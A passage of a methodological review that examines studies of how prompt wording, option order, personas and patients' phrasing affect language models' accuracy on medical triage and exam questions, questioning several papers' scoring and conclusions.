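The percentages also appear to be shares of variance, which squares each spread and so makes small ones look smaller. Before squaring, the figure for prompts (0.091) is more than half the figure for repeats (0.17). Franc and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt matters less than the model's own inconsistency. This is fair for total variation, but someone choosing between prompts 2 and 4 should care much more about the 25 points.

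Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy here. Prompt 8 produced the most consistent answers but the second-lowest accuracy. In the self-care study, GPT-4.1 was most consistent under the default prompt, where it got every self-care case wrong every time.

### Which prompt is better and how much prompts matter

Kopka and Feufel compared three prompts to see which produced the most correct answers. Their comparison depends on the gold labels, and its result applies to those particular prompts. Franc and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in a triage rating comes from the choice of prompt. Their calculation treats the nine prompts as a sample of all the prompts physicians might write, and it needs no gold labels.

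A published abstract of the START study, by Franc and colleagues (2024), reports the same number of responses and the same shares of variation as the full paper, but an accuracy of 61.4% instead of 63.9%. Revising the gold labels would produce this pattern, though neither publication explains the discrepancy.

Researchers could answer both questions with either data set, because every prompt was run ten times on every patient. A gage analysis of the self-care data, run separately for each model, would show whether prompts affect GPT-5.2 less than they affect the older models. The START data already include accuracy for each prompt, but Franc and colleagues describe their prompts as a convenience sample, too small for firm conclusions about what makes a prompt effective.

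Evaluations on real patients rarely use such a design. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* tested seven models on 39,375 patients with a single fixed prompt, so, like the ChatGPT Health test, it could not measure prompt sensitivity. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used records from 16,107 visits to a German emergency department. Only a structured, stepwise prompt brought a model close to the level of agreement between nurses (a weighted kappa of 0.75, compared with as low as 0.18 elsewhere in the study). They also found that repeated answers varied substantially in 23% of cases. They conclude that structured prompting seems to matter more than the choice of model, a much larger role for prompts than the 4% in the START study might suggest.

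Other recent studies use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" to describe how similar answers are in meaning. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran five diagnostic reasoning prompts 100 times each on 518 exam questions and 90 rare-disease cases. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

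Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, applied the method to 15 questions about bird flu and found average scores of 0.93–0.97 out of 1. GPT-5 scored higher across five reworded versions of a question than across repeats of the original. The rewording score compares the average of 30 answers to each version, which removes much of the random variation, so the higher score does not show that rewording changes the answers less than repetition does. Scores also look high because two answers with no similarity at all would score 0.5. For triage, the bigger problem is that "see a doctor today" and "see a doctor this week" are close in meaning but can belong to different triage levels.

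### Why an improved prompt needs fresh cases

If a model keeps telling one patient with a harmless rash to see a doctor, a researcher can add a line about rashes to the prompt. Accuracy on the benchmark will rise, but the model might then tell a patient with a dangerous rash to stay home. Researchers can detect this problem only by testing the prompt on cases they didn't use to write it.

In *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo to calculate an early-warning score, which adds up points for vital signs and alertness, for 1,854 simulated patients. With a short prompt that named the score without explaining it, both models were right about 63–64% of the time. The team examined the errors, which included inconsistent scoring rules and faulty addition, and wrote a new prompt to prevent them.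 They also simplified how the patient data described alertness. When they retested the models on the same patients, accuracy rose to 96.2% for GPT-4o and 100% for GPT-4-Turbo.

Much of this gain would probably carry over to new patients, because the task is arithmetic with fixed rules. However, the 100% result is not an estimate of accuracy on new patients, and part of the gain may come from the change to the data. Repeated runs were also essential, because single runs of GPT-4-Turbo with the original prompt ranged from 26.6% to 96.6%. A team that ran each prompt once could have found a gain as small as 3 points or as large as 73.

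Kopka and Feufel's prompts carry less risk of this kind because they took the instructions from existing theories and used a pretest only to check that the models followed them and formatted their answers correctly. But the main result is based on 13 self-care cases, 10 of which improved with the recognition-primed prompt. Testing on a new set of posts with many more self-care cases and emergencies would show whether the gain holds and how the prompt affects accuracy on emergencies.

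In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) took the worked examples for their prompts from a pool of 40 messages, separate from the 300 on which they tested the models. This keeps test cases and their answers out of the prompts, but it does not correct for picking the best result afterwards. Zhou and Li tested six models, each with three different numbers of examples, and the best of these 18 results on the same 300 messages is likely to be partly due to luck. To measure the winner's real advantage, they would need to test both it and the prompt it is meant to replace on the same new messages, since these might be easier than the original 300.

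## Medical exam questions under different templates: worked examples, personas and option order

Zhou and Li added worked examples to their triage prompts to help the model, but on medical exam questions, worked examples have made one model much less accurate. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, on 4,183 four-option questions from MedMCQA. They changed the instructions around each question and, separately, the order of its options. Accuracy changed a lot in both experiments, but part of the change probably comes from the scoring.

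### Five prompts for MedGemma

The prompt comparison used the 4-billion-parameter version of the model (4B). The model had to give only the answer letter under the direct prompt and reason first under the step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompt. Two other prompts included three solved questions before the real one, and a minimal prompt contained only the question and its options. The model always produced its most probable next word, so run-to-run noise should be close to zero.

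| Prompt | Accuracy | 95% interval | Position bias | Share of answers that were A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 47.6% | 46.1–49.1% | 0.137 | 45.9% |
| Step by step | 41.9% | 40.4–43.3% | 0.275 | 52.3% |
| Three worked examples, direct | 35.7% | 34.3–37.0% | 0.472 | 76.0% |
| Three worked examples, step by step | 40.8% | 39.4–42.3% | 0.413 | 68.4% |
| Minimal | 43.0% | 41.5–44.6% | 0.096 | 41.2% |

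Position bias measures how far the model's mix of letters departs from the mix of correct answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan define it as:

position bias = ¼ × the sum, over A, B, C and D, of |share of the model's answers − share of correct answers|

A value of 0 means the two mixes match. The published values are too high for this formula. The formula gives 0.07 for the direct prompt and 0.22 for the direct prompt with worked examples when applied to the paper's answer shares, about half the values in the table. The ranking of the five prompts stays the same.

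When given worked examples and asked for a direct answer, MedGemma chose A for 76% of questions, although A is correct for only 32.2%. A program that always answered A would have scored 3.5 points lower. The answer letters in the three examples may have caused the excess of A answers. The team also tried examples that balanced the four letters, which could have shown whether this was the cause, but the paper gives accuracy only for the five prompts above.

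The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by a net 5.7 points. It turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, so correctness changed on 30% of the questions.

MedGemma's score in this study is also lower than Google's figures. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B model 55.7% on MedMCQA, 8.1 points above the direct prompt's result. The gap is much wider on PubMedQA, where Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 45.8% for the 4B model and 38.2% for the 27B model with the full abstract. Google reports 73.4% for the 4B model, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 77.2% for the 27B. Different prompts, output limits or scoring programs could each contribute, but gaps of 28 and 39 points suggest that something in the newer study's set-up substantially lowered the models' scores.

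### Step-by-step answers and the program that read them

Sadanandan and Behzadan counted a reply as wrong if their program could not find an answer in it. This happened for 1.4% of direct replies and 2.1% of step-by-step replies. They argue that this 0.7-point difference cannot explain a 5.7-point drop. That is true, but their argument does not account for replies in which the program extracted a letter other than the model's answer.

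One of the paper's examples looks like such a case. A six-month-old has a curd-like white patch in the mouth that leaves a red area when rubbed. The correct answer is D, candidiasis (thrush), and MedGemma chose it under the direct prompt. Under the step-by-step prompt, it went through the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis". It explained why tuberculosis was unlikely, moved on to B, and hit the 256-token limit before reaching a conclusion. The paper records its answer as A.

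The program takes the first valid answer it finds, which in this reply is the letter heading the first option. MedGemma had probably not chosen tuberculosis. The paper does not count how many replies were misread this way. Such misreadings would increase the share of A answers, which rose from 45.9% to 52.3%, but so would a real preference for the first option.

Sadanandan and Behzadan instead suggest that the model's reasoning leads it away from correct answers. In another example, it identifies colchicine as a treatment for acute gout, then discusses side effects and ends with allopurinol, which is wrong for an acute attack. Some of the drop may well come from this kind of reasoning. A rerun with a longer output limit, and a program that looks only for a marked final answer, would show how much.

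Better grading programs reduce the problem but do not remove it. The tolerant grader that Warner and colleagues built for Medmarks can still mark a reply wrong when the correct answer appears only in the middle of a paragraph.

### Reading the letter probabilities directly

In cloze scoring, the evaluator reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should begin, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The model generates no text, so there is no reply to parse and no output limit to hit.

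| | Questions | Accuracy | 95% interval | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct prompt | 4,183 | 47.6% | 46.1–49.1% | 0.137 |
| 4B, cloze scoring | 4,183 | 51.8% | 50.3–53.3% | 0.013 |
| 27B, cloze scoring | 1,000 | 64.5% | 61.4–67.1% | 0.054 |

For the 4B model, the gain is 4.2 points, which is odd if both methods used the same prompt. The direct method also took the most probable next token, so the two methods should have differed only on replies that didn't start with an answer letter. Replies with no readable letter made up 1.4% of the total, so they explain at most 1.4 points. The other 2.8 points or more would have to come from replies in which the program found a letter other than the most probable one.

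Most of the preference for A also disappeared with cloze scoring. This is consistent with the program picking up stray letters, but a difference between the two prompts could also have caused it.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the models hold more medical knowledge than their generated answers show. For the 4B model, it is at least as likely that the program misread correct answers. For the 27B model, they describe a recovery of 26.3 points, but they get this figure by subtracting its 38.2% on PubMedQA from its 64.5% on MedMCQA. The two datasets have different questions and answer formats, and the paper gives no generated-answer result for the 27B model on MedMCQA, so the size of its gain is unknown.

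### The 59.1% flip rate

In the second experiment, Sadanandan and Behzadan kept the direct prompt and reordered the options in four ways. They shuffled them at random, moved them all along by one place, moved them all along by two, or swapped wrong options while leaving the correct one in place. The flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's prediction changed, averaged 59.1% over the four reorderings.

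This would mean that MedGemma's answers depend more on where an option stands than on what it says. But the accuracy figures point to a simpler explanation, which is that the scoring program did not follow the options to their new letters. The last column of this table shows the accuracy to expect if MedGemma had kept choosing exactly the same options and the program had marked it against the old letters:

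| Order of options | Flip rate | Reported accuracy | Expected with the old answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Random shuffle | 57.8% | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| Moved by one place | 72.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Moved by two places | 69.7% | 21.9% | 17.5% |
| Wrong options swapped | 36.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

When every option moves along, the correct one always gets a new letter, so every correct choice would count as wrong. The only credit would come from the 52.4% of wrong choices, about a third of which would land on the old letter by chance. That gives 17.5%. When only wrong options move, the old answer key is still right and accuracy should stay the same, as it did. (The paper's text gives a drop of 8.9 points here, but its table shows none.)

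The flip rate for the swap also fits. If the swap exchanged two of the three wrong options, a model that kept choosing the same wrong option would appear to change its answer on about 35% of questions.

Accuracy below the 25% chance level could also arise if MedGemma had memorised the letter for each question and repeated it regardless of option order. Another experiment in the same paper makes this unlikely. For permutation voting, the team ran 1,000 questions in four option orders, matched each letter to its original option, and took the most common choice. Accuracy for a single order averaged 45.1%, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points between orders. The average could not be this high if reordering cut accuracy to between 20% and 27%.

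The voting experiment is therefore a better measure of MedGemma's sensitivity to option order. Its answers agreed across orders 70.0% of the time on average, so order matters a good deal for this model, but the loss of accuracy is a few points rather than 20 or more. On one anatomy question shown in the paper, MedGemma answered B both before and after the options moved.

Voting scored 49.0% (46.0–52.1%), about 4 points better than the average single order, but used four times as much computation. The direct prompt scored 47.6% on the full set in its original order, and voting's improvement over that could be due to chance.

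Some answers also change between prompts because the question is flawed. A physician working with Warner and colleagues found MedMCQA items that nobody could answer as written, including one whose four options were only "A", "B", "C" and "D". A model can only guess at these, and its guess may change with any small edit to the prompt.

### Five small models and a physician persona

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, tested five models that run on an ordinary computer. They answered 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA in five prompt styles:

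- **Original:** a standard instruction to choose the correct option
- **Formal:** clinical language, beginning "You are a medical expert"
- **Simplified:** everyday language
- **Roleplay:** the model is a physician taking a licensing exam
- **Direct:** the question and options with very little else

Hariprasad's consistency score is the share of the five prompts that produced the most common answer. If a model gives A, B, B, B and A, the score is 3/5, or 0.60. The useful range is narrower than 0 to 1 because random guessing would average about 0.50 with four options and 0.56 with yes, no and maybe.

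The table shows the four models trained to follow instructions. Overall accuracy is the accuracy of the most common answer, and "no valid answer" is the share of all replies in which the program found none.

| | Consistency | Overall accuracy | No valid answer | Roleplay accuracy | Accuracy in the other four styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MedQA** | | | | | |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.698 | 48.0% | 10.5% | 26.5% | 42.5–48.0% |
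| Llama 3.2 | 0.776 | 49.0% | 0.8% | 47.0% | 43.5–47.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.888 | 40.0% | 2.1% | 35.0% | 35.0–39.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 45.0% | 4.7% | 34.0% | 41.5–50.5% |
| **MedMCQA** | | | | | |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.730 | 53.0% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 48.5–52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.774 | 55.5% | 1.5% | 48.0% | 50.5–56.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.851 | 43.5% | 0.9% | 40.5% | 38.0–44.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.812 | 45.5% | 4.7% | 41.5% | 42.5–44.5% |
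| **PubMedQA** | | | | | |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.830 | 48.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 31.0–53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.807 | 65.0% | 2.8% | 65.0% | 51.0–64.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.845 | 33.0% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 28.0–47.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.825 | 42.5% | 7.2% | 34.5% | 39.5–45.5% |

On MedQA, Phi-3 Mini scored 48.0% with the direct prompt and 26.5% when prompted to roleplay as a physician, a loss of 43 questions out of 200. Hariprasad concludes that roleplay consistently lowers accuracy and that developers of health tools should avoid it. In the table, roleplay has the lowest accuracy or ties for lowest in 8 of the 12 rows, but it has the highest for Llama 3.2 on PubMedQA.

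The roleplay prompt may have lowered accuracy because replies were cut off, rather than because of its persona. The formal prompt also gives the model a role, and Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5% with it on MedQA. In the abbreviated prompts printed in the paper, roleplay is the only one of the five that does not ask for the letter alone. The sample replies to it start with "The correct answer is", while several replies to the other prompts are a bare letter. Hariprasad cut every reply off after 10 tokens, so a slightly longer opening would have left no room for the letter.

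Phi-3 Mini gave 105 replies without a valid answer on MedQA across all five prompt styles, and the paper does not break these down by style. If all of them came from roleplay, 53 of the model's 95 valid roleplay answers were right (56%), and the persona did no harm. The same extreme assumption gives 44% for Mistral 7B, still about 6 points below its direct prompt.

PubMedQA offers a partial check because Phi-3 Mini always gave a valid answer there, so cut-off replies cannot explain differences in accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 31.0% with the direct prompt to 53.5% with the formal one. This 22.5-point range is slightly wider than the one on MedQA and is the study's best evidence of real prompt sensitivity. The physician persona does not explain it, since roleplay came third of the five prompt styles.

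The fifth model, Meditron-7B, had extra training on medical text but none in following instructions. It failed to give a valid answer in 99.0% of its PubMedQA replies and about 23% of its MedQA replies. Its accuracy on MedQA was 4.0% with the original prompt and 26.5–30.5% with the others, so the 4.0% almost certainly reflects the format of its replies much more than its medical knowledge.

### Consistent answers are not more often correct

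Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three datasets and the least accurate of the four in the table. Llama 3.2 was the most accurate on all three, but its consistency was middling or low. Hariprasad calls consistency and accuracy independent. Four models are too few to establish that, but results for individual questions support it for Gemma 2.

On MedQA, Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five prompt styles to 127 of the 200 questions, and 50 of those answers (39%) were correct. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was correct about 41% of the time, so answers that stayed the same across all five styles were no more likely to be correct.

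This matters for Sadanandan and Behzadan's suggestion that a clinical system could use agreement across option orders as a confidence signal and decline to answer when agreement is low. They do not report whether MedGemma was more accurate on questions with high agreement. It may have been more accurate on them, since changing the option order is a different test from changing the wording. Anyone who wants to use agreement this way needs to check whether it predicts correct answers for their particular model.

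### Frontier models and shuffled options

The models in these two studies are small, and newer, larger ones are much less sensitive to option order. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, gave four recent models the same 100 MedQA questions in original and shuffled order:

| | Original order | Shuffled | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 92% | 1 | 1 |
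| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 95% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 1 | 1 |

On 300 questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points, so GPT-5.5's gain in the smaller test was probably chance. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4–6% on medical questions after similar reordering. The question sets differ, but the smaller changes here are consistent with models having become less sensitive to reordering.

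Results are similar for open models on surgical questions. *SurgiQ* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options made little difference to most of 35 models. Qwen2.5-32B and MedMO-8B lost the most accuracy, and a few models improved slightly.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a very different result for GPT-4o mini, an older small model. After the options were shuffled, its accuracy on 200 MedQA questions fell from 76.5% to 32.0%, and it chose the same option in both orders only 28.5% of the time. Both 32.0% and 28.5% are close to the 25% expected from chance. Scoring the shuffled questions against the old answer letters would produce a drop like this, and probably did for MedGemma, but GPT-4o mini's 42.5% on shuffled MedMCQA questions fits that explanation less well. Until the scoring is checked, this result is weak evidence that the model ignores what the options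 say.

Accuracy on MedQA is stable partly because the questions have become easy for models. A model that is sure of 95 answers in 100 has few left to change. Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 points when the answer options were shuffled, but that was on M-ARC, a much harder set on which the models that Warner and colleagues tested average 37%.

Warner and colleagues also compared two versions of Medbullets, a set of licensing-style questions, one with four options and one that adds a fifth, wrong option. The longer list lowered accuracy more for small models than for large ones, and more for Grok 4 than for other frontier models. This shows how much a multiple-choice score depends on the options offered, although it is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

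Afrasyab found something similar after deleting the correct option and adding "None of the other answers is correct". Although the prompt said that such an option might be right, the models still chose a specific wrong answer on 6–18% of the 100 questions. Models evidently handle reordered options much better than the absence of the correct one.

There is much less evidence on rewording. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced words and rearranged sentences in 100 MedMCQA questions, but used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and older medical models. The reported fall from 98–99% to 94–95% is in the share of valid responses, although the paper's conclusion calls it accuracy. These studies largely do not test whether careful rewording changes a frontier model's exam score, and a score that is stable under shuffling may still change under rewording.

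### From exam letters to triage levels

The sizes of these effects cannot be assumed to hold for ChatGPT Health or other large models, since they do not transfer reliably even between small ones. MedGemma 4B is a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, but Gemma showed little fixed preference for any letter when Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues rearranged the triage options.

In an exam, the letter of the correct answer varies between questions, so a model that favours A makes errors in no particular clinical direction. In the ChatGPT Health template, however, A always means staying at home, so the same preference would appear as systematic under-triage, which a reader could easily mistake for poor clinical judgement. Worked examples could have a similar effect if most of them illustrate the same triage level.

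Flip rates in triage should also be reported with the size of the change, because an answer can move by one level or by three. Since the levels are ordered, an evaluator who combines several answers can take the median instead of the most common answer, so that a single extreme answer has little influence.

The persona result provides little evidence about triage. One of the nine prompts in the START study gave GPT-4 the role of a paramedic, but the study did not test the same prompt without the role.

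Extraction errors carry over most directly from exams to triage, where they can be more misleading. Suppose a model discusses the four triage levels in order before choosing D, the emergency level, but the program records the first letter it finds, which is A. The benchmark will then score the model as having told an emergency patient to stay at home.

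## Rewording by doctors and patients

Experimenters chose the prompt styles and option orders in the exam studies, but doctors and patients vary their wording without planning to, and they often change the information too. A patient who writes "bad headache" instead of "sudden, severe headache" has left out that the pain came on suddenly. Experiments that use people's own wording are more realistic than those that use a list of styles, but they make it harder to tell what caused a change in accuracy.

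### Twelve ways to instruct a model

Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, asked medical professionals to write instructions for 16 tasks on hospital notes. Ten were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had diabetes or would die during the hospital stay, and six required a list, such as every drug in the note. The writers included doctors, nurses and medical editors from several countries. They saw a description of each task and an invented note, but never the models' answers. The team hired 20 people and dropped the eight who wrote poor instructions or did not finish, which left 12 phrasings of each task.

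The team tested seven small open models. It used cloze scoring on the yes/no tasks, so unreadable replies cannot explain those results. The gap between the best and worst phrasing reached 0.6 in ROC-AUC on the yes/no tasks (chance is 0.5). On the list tasks, the gap reached 0.4 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses items or adds wrong ones.

Those gaps are extreme cases. The next table averages the paper's results over the ten yes/no tasks. The spread is the standard deviation across phrasings.

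| Model | Type | Average ROC-AUC | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | General | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | General | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Clinical Camel 13B | Medical, paired with Llama 2 13B | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | General | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Asclepius 7B | Medical, paired with Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Alpaca 7B | General | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Medical, paired with Alpaca 7B | 0.64 | 0.08 |

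These averages give little support to the abstract's claim that the medical models are "especially brittle". Asclepius varied slightly less than its general counterpart, and Clinical Camel varied about as much as its own. MedAlpaca varied more than Alpaca, but Alpaca was close to chance under most phrasings, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The clearer result is that medical training did not improve accuracy in two of the three pairs.

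The spread also varied by task. Mistral's was 0.01 for diabetes and 0.18 for whether a patient could make their own decisions. The ability to make decisions is more open to interpretation than diabetes, so the 12 writers may have asked somewhat different questions about it. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues removed poor instructions but report no separate check that the rest meant the same thing.

The fairness analysis compared how well the models predicted death in hospital for different groups of patients. Llama 2 7B scored up to 0.21 lower for non-White patients than for White patients, and Asclepius up to 0.35 lower. The largest gaps between men and women were 0.16 for Llama 2 7B and 0.19 for Asclepius. The size of the gap depended on the phrasing, so a fairness result from one prompt may not hold for another. But the sample had only 49 non-White patients, and the gaps reported here are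 the largest among 12 phrasings, so chance probably accounts for part of them.

The seven models are now very old, and the evidence on stronger ones is mixed. GPT-4's accuracy varied over a 25-point range across physicians' nine prompts for the START disaster protocol. In the ChatGPT Health replication, rewriting the cases as patient messages changed the average accuracy of six frontier models by less than 3 points when the type of answer stayed the same. Because the replication reworded the cases rather than a doctor's instructions, it does not show that newer models are no longer sensitive to instructions.

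### Nine changes to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a summary and a patient's question, and 147 Reddit posts, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. A small model, Llama 3 8B, changed the tone or gender, and a program made the other changes.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med replied in free text. Llama 3 8B then labelled each reply by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a resource such as a test or referral. The team checked these labels by hand.

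All the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their advice could change even when the message did not. The team therefore sent the original messages again, measured how often the advice changed, and subtracted that rate from the rate for altered messages. The results below are these differences in percentage points. The fourth column of figures shows how much more often the models wrongly advised self-management, judged against clinicians' labels for 60–80% of the cases.

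| Change to the message | Home advice changed | Visit advice changed | Resource advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home | Could clinical meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 | Yes, "very" and "really" can raise severity |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | Yes, symptoms become less certain |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 | Yes, sex affects which causes are likely |
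| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | Yes, a fact is missing |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Rarely, if an error garbles a drug name |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | No |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 | Rarely, if a space splits a number |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | No |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | No |

Gourabathina and colleagues treat all nine changes as preserving the clinical content. The last column uses a stricter standard. In one of their examples, "I've developed a rash" becomes "I think I've developed a rash", and a doctor might reasonably respond differently to the two statements. Changing the patient's gender can matter even for a condition that affects both sexes, because a young woman with new headaches and a seizure might be pregnant.

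The two changes of tone had the largest effects on home advice and are also among the changes most likely to alter meaning. But altered meaning does not fully explain the results. Colourful language should, if anything, make a case sound more urgent, yet it produced the largest increase in wrong advice to manage at home.

The cleanest evidence of prompt sensitivity comes from capitals, lower case and exclamation marks, which changed home advice by 5–7 points and the other two kinds of advice by 1–2.5. A check at temperature 0 makes even these figures less certain. According to the paper's text, altering the messages in this check changed 24% of recommendations on average, from a baseline of zero. But the paper's table gives 24% as the baseline and at most 25% for any of the five formatting changes, which would mean that formatting had almost no effect.

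In a separate test, the team measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 cases, mostly exam-style questions. Accuracy fell by 5–9 points after each of seven changes, averaging about 7, in both written vignettes and simulated conversations. On the vignettes, it fell by 8.0 points when the text was in all capitals and by 7.7 when the gender was swapped. Such similar drops are odd for such different changes, and something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

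The effects also differed by gender. After the program added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

### The same cases read by medical students

A model that changes its advice when a case is reworded might be overreacting to style, or it might be responding to something a clinician would notice too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students and four models answer the same yes/no questions about home management, a visit and resources. The questions were about 800 texts, all versions of 200 original cases. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

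The paper concludes that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text (a) predicts the answer to the altered one (b):

mutual information = sum over all answer pairs of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Higher mutual information is meant to indicate more stable advice, but it also depends on how varied the answers are. The models' answers varied little, because they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a resource. Suppose a model recommends home management for 2% of patients and never changes an answer. Its mutual information is 0.10 (with natural logarithms). A student who recommends it for half of patients and changes one answer in four scores higher, at 0.13, despite being less stable. So on these two questions, the measure cannot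 show that the models were more sensitive.

A second experiment turned 100 written cases into conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient, then summarized the patient's replies. The students' advice changed more than the models'. When given the summaries, the students recommended home management over 30% more often and resources about 20% less often.

Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have hidden or omitted relevant facts. This is likely, because the AI patient was instructed to answer only the question asked, so anything the AI doctor did not ask about could be left out. In that case, the models' steadier advice is not necessarily a strength, because a model that recommends tests for nearly everyone will still do so when an important symptom is missing.

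### People using chatbots on ten scenarios

The studies so far gave the model text that someone had prepared. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, let members of the public decide what to type. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

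The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level of care correct** | | | |
| Model given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant using the model | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |
| **At least one relevant condition named** | | | |
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
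| Model during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group chose the right level about as often as the chatbot users and named a relevant condition more often.

The gap between the models' accuracy and the participants' is not a measure of prompt sensitivity because, for the conditions, part of it arose after the models had replied. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. Participants' final answers then included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. Participants had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, only about a third of which were correct, and they did little better than picking at random.

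Much of the first loss comes from missing facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of these, the participant added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

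The answer format also changed. Models working alone chose from the five levels of care, but in conversation they wrote prose and the participant chose the level. This change could explain part of the difference in the level-of-care score, but the study was not designed to measure the effect of answer format.

Bean and colleagues cite two conversations as an extreme case of inconsistency. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar messages, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. But only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o was not responding to the same information. The first answer was still dangerous, since a severe headache with a stiff neck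 can also mean meningitis.

The released conversations would allow a cleaner comparison. A clinician could list the facts in a participant's first message and write a tidy version containing only those facts. Researchers would then give a model three texts and ask for a level of care in the same format each time:

- the full scenario
- the tidy version with the participant's facts
- the participant's own message

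Comparing the first two would show how much missing facts reduce accuracy, and comparing the last two would show how much wording affects it.

Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants chose the right triage level 57.3% of the time, close to the 56.3% average for the models alone, and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted those of real people. The tone experiments may have the same weakness, because a language model wrote the anxious and dramatic messages.

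### Equivalent rewording and changed information

Two versions of a case are equivalent if a clinician would learn the same facts from either one and recommend the same urgency. A model is prompt-sensitive if its answers differ more between equivalent versions than between repeated runs of the same version. If a version adds, removes or alters a relevant fact, a different answer may be correct, and that version needs a new gold label before the model's answer can be scored.

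Adding the patient's own opinion to a question is a borderline case of rewording. Kusa, Mosca and Lipani (2023), in *Dr LLM, what do I have?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 short descriptions of common illnesses. With an open question, both models included the right disease among the possibilities about 80% of the time. GPT-4's rate fell to 68% when the user suggested one wrong disease and to 65% when the user suggested two. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was stable when parts of the patient's record were missing but highly susceptible to opinions stated as fact.

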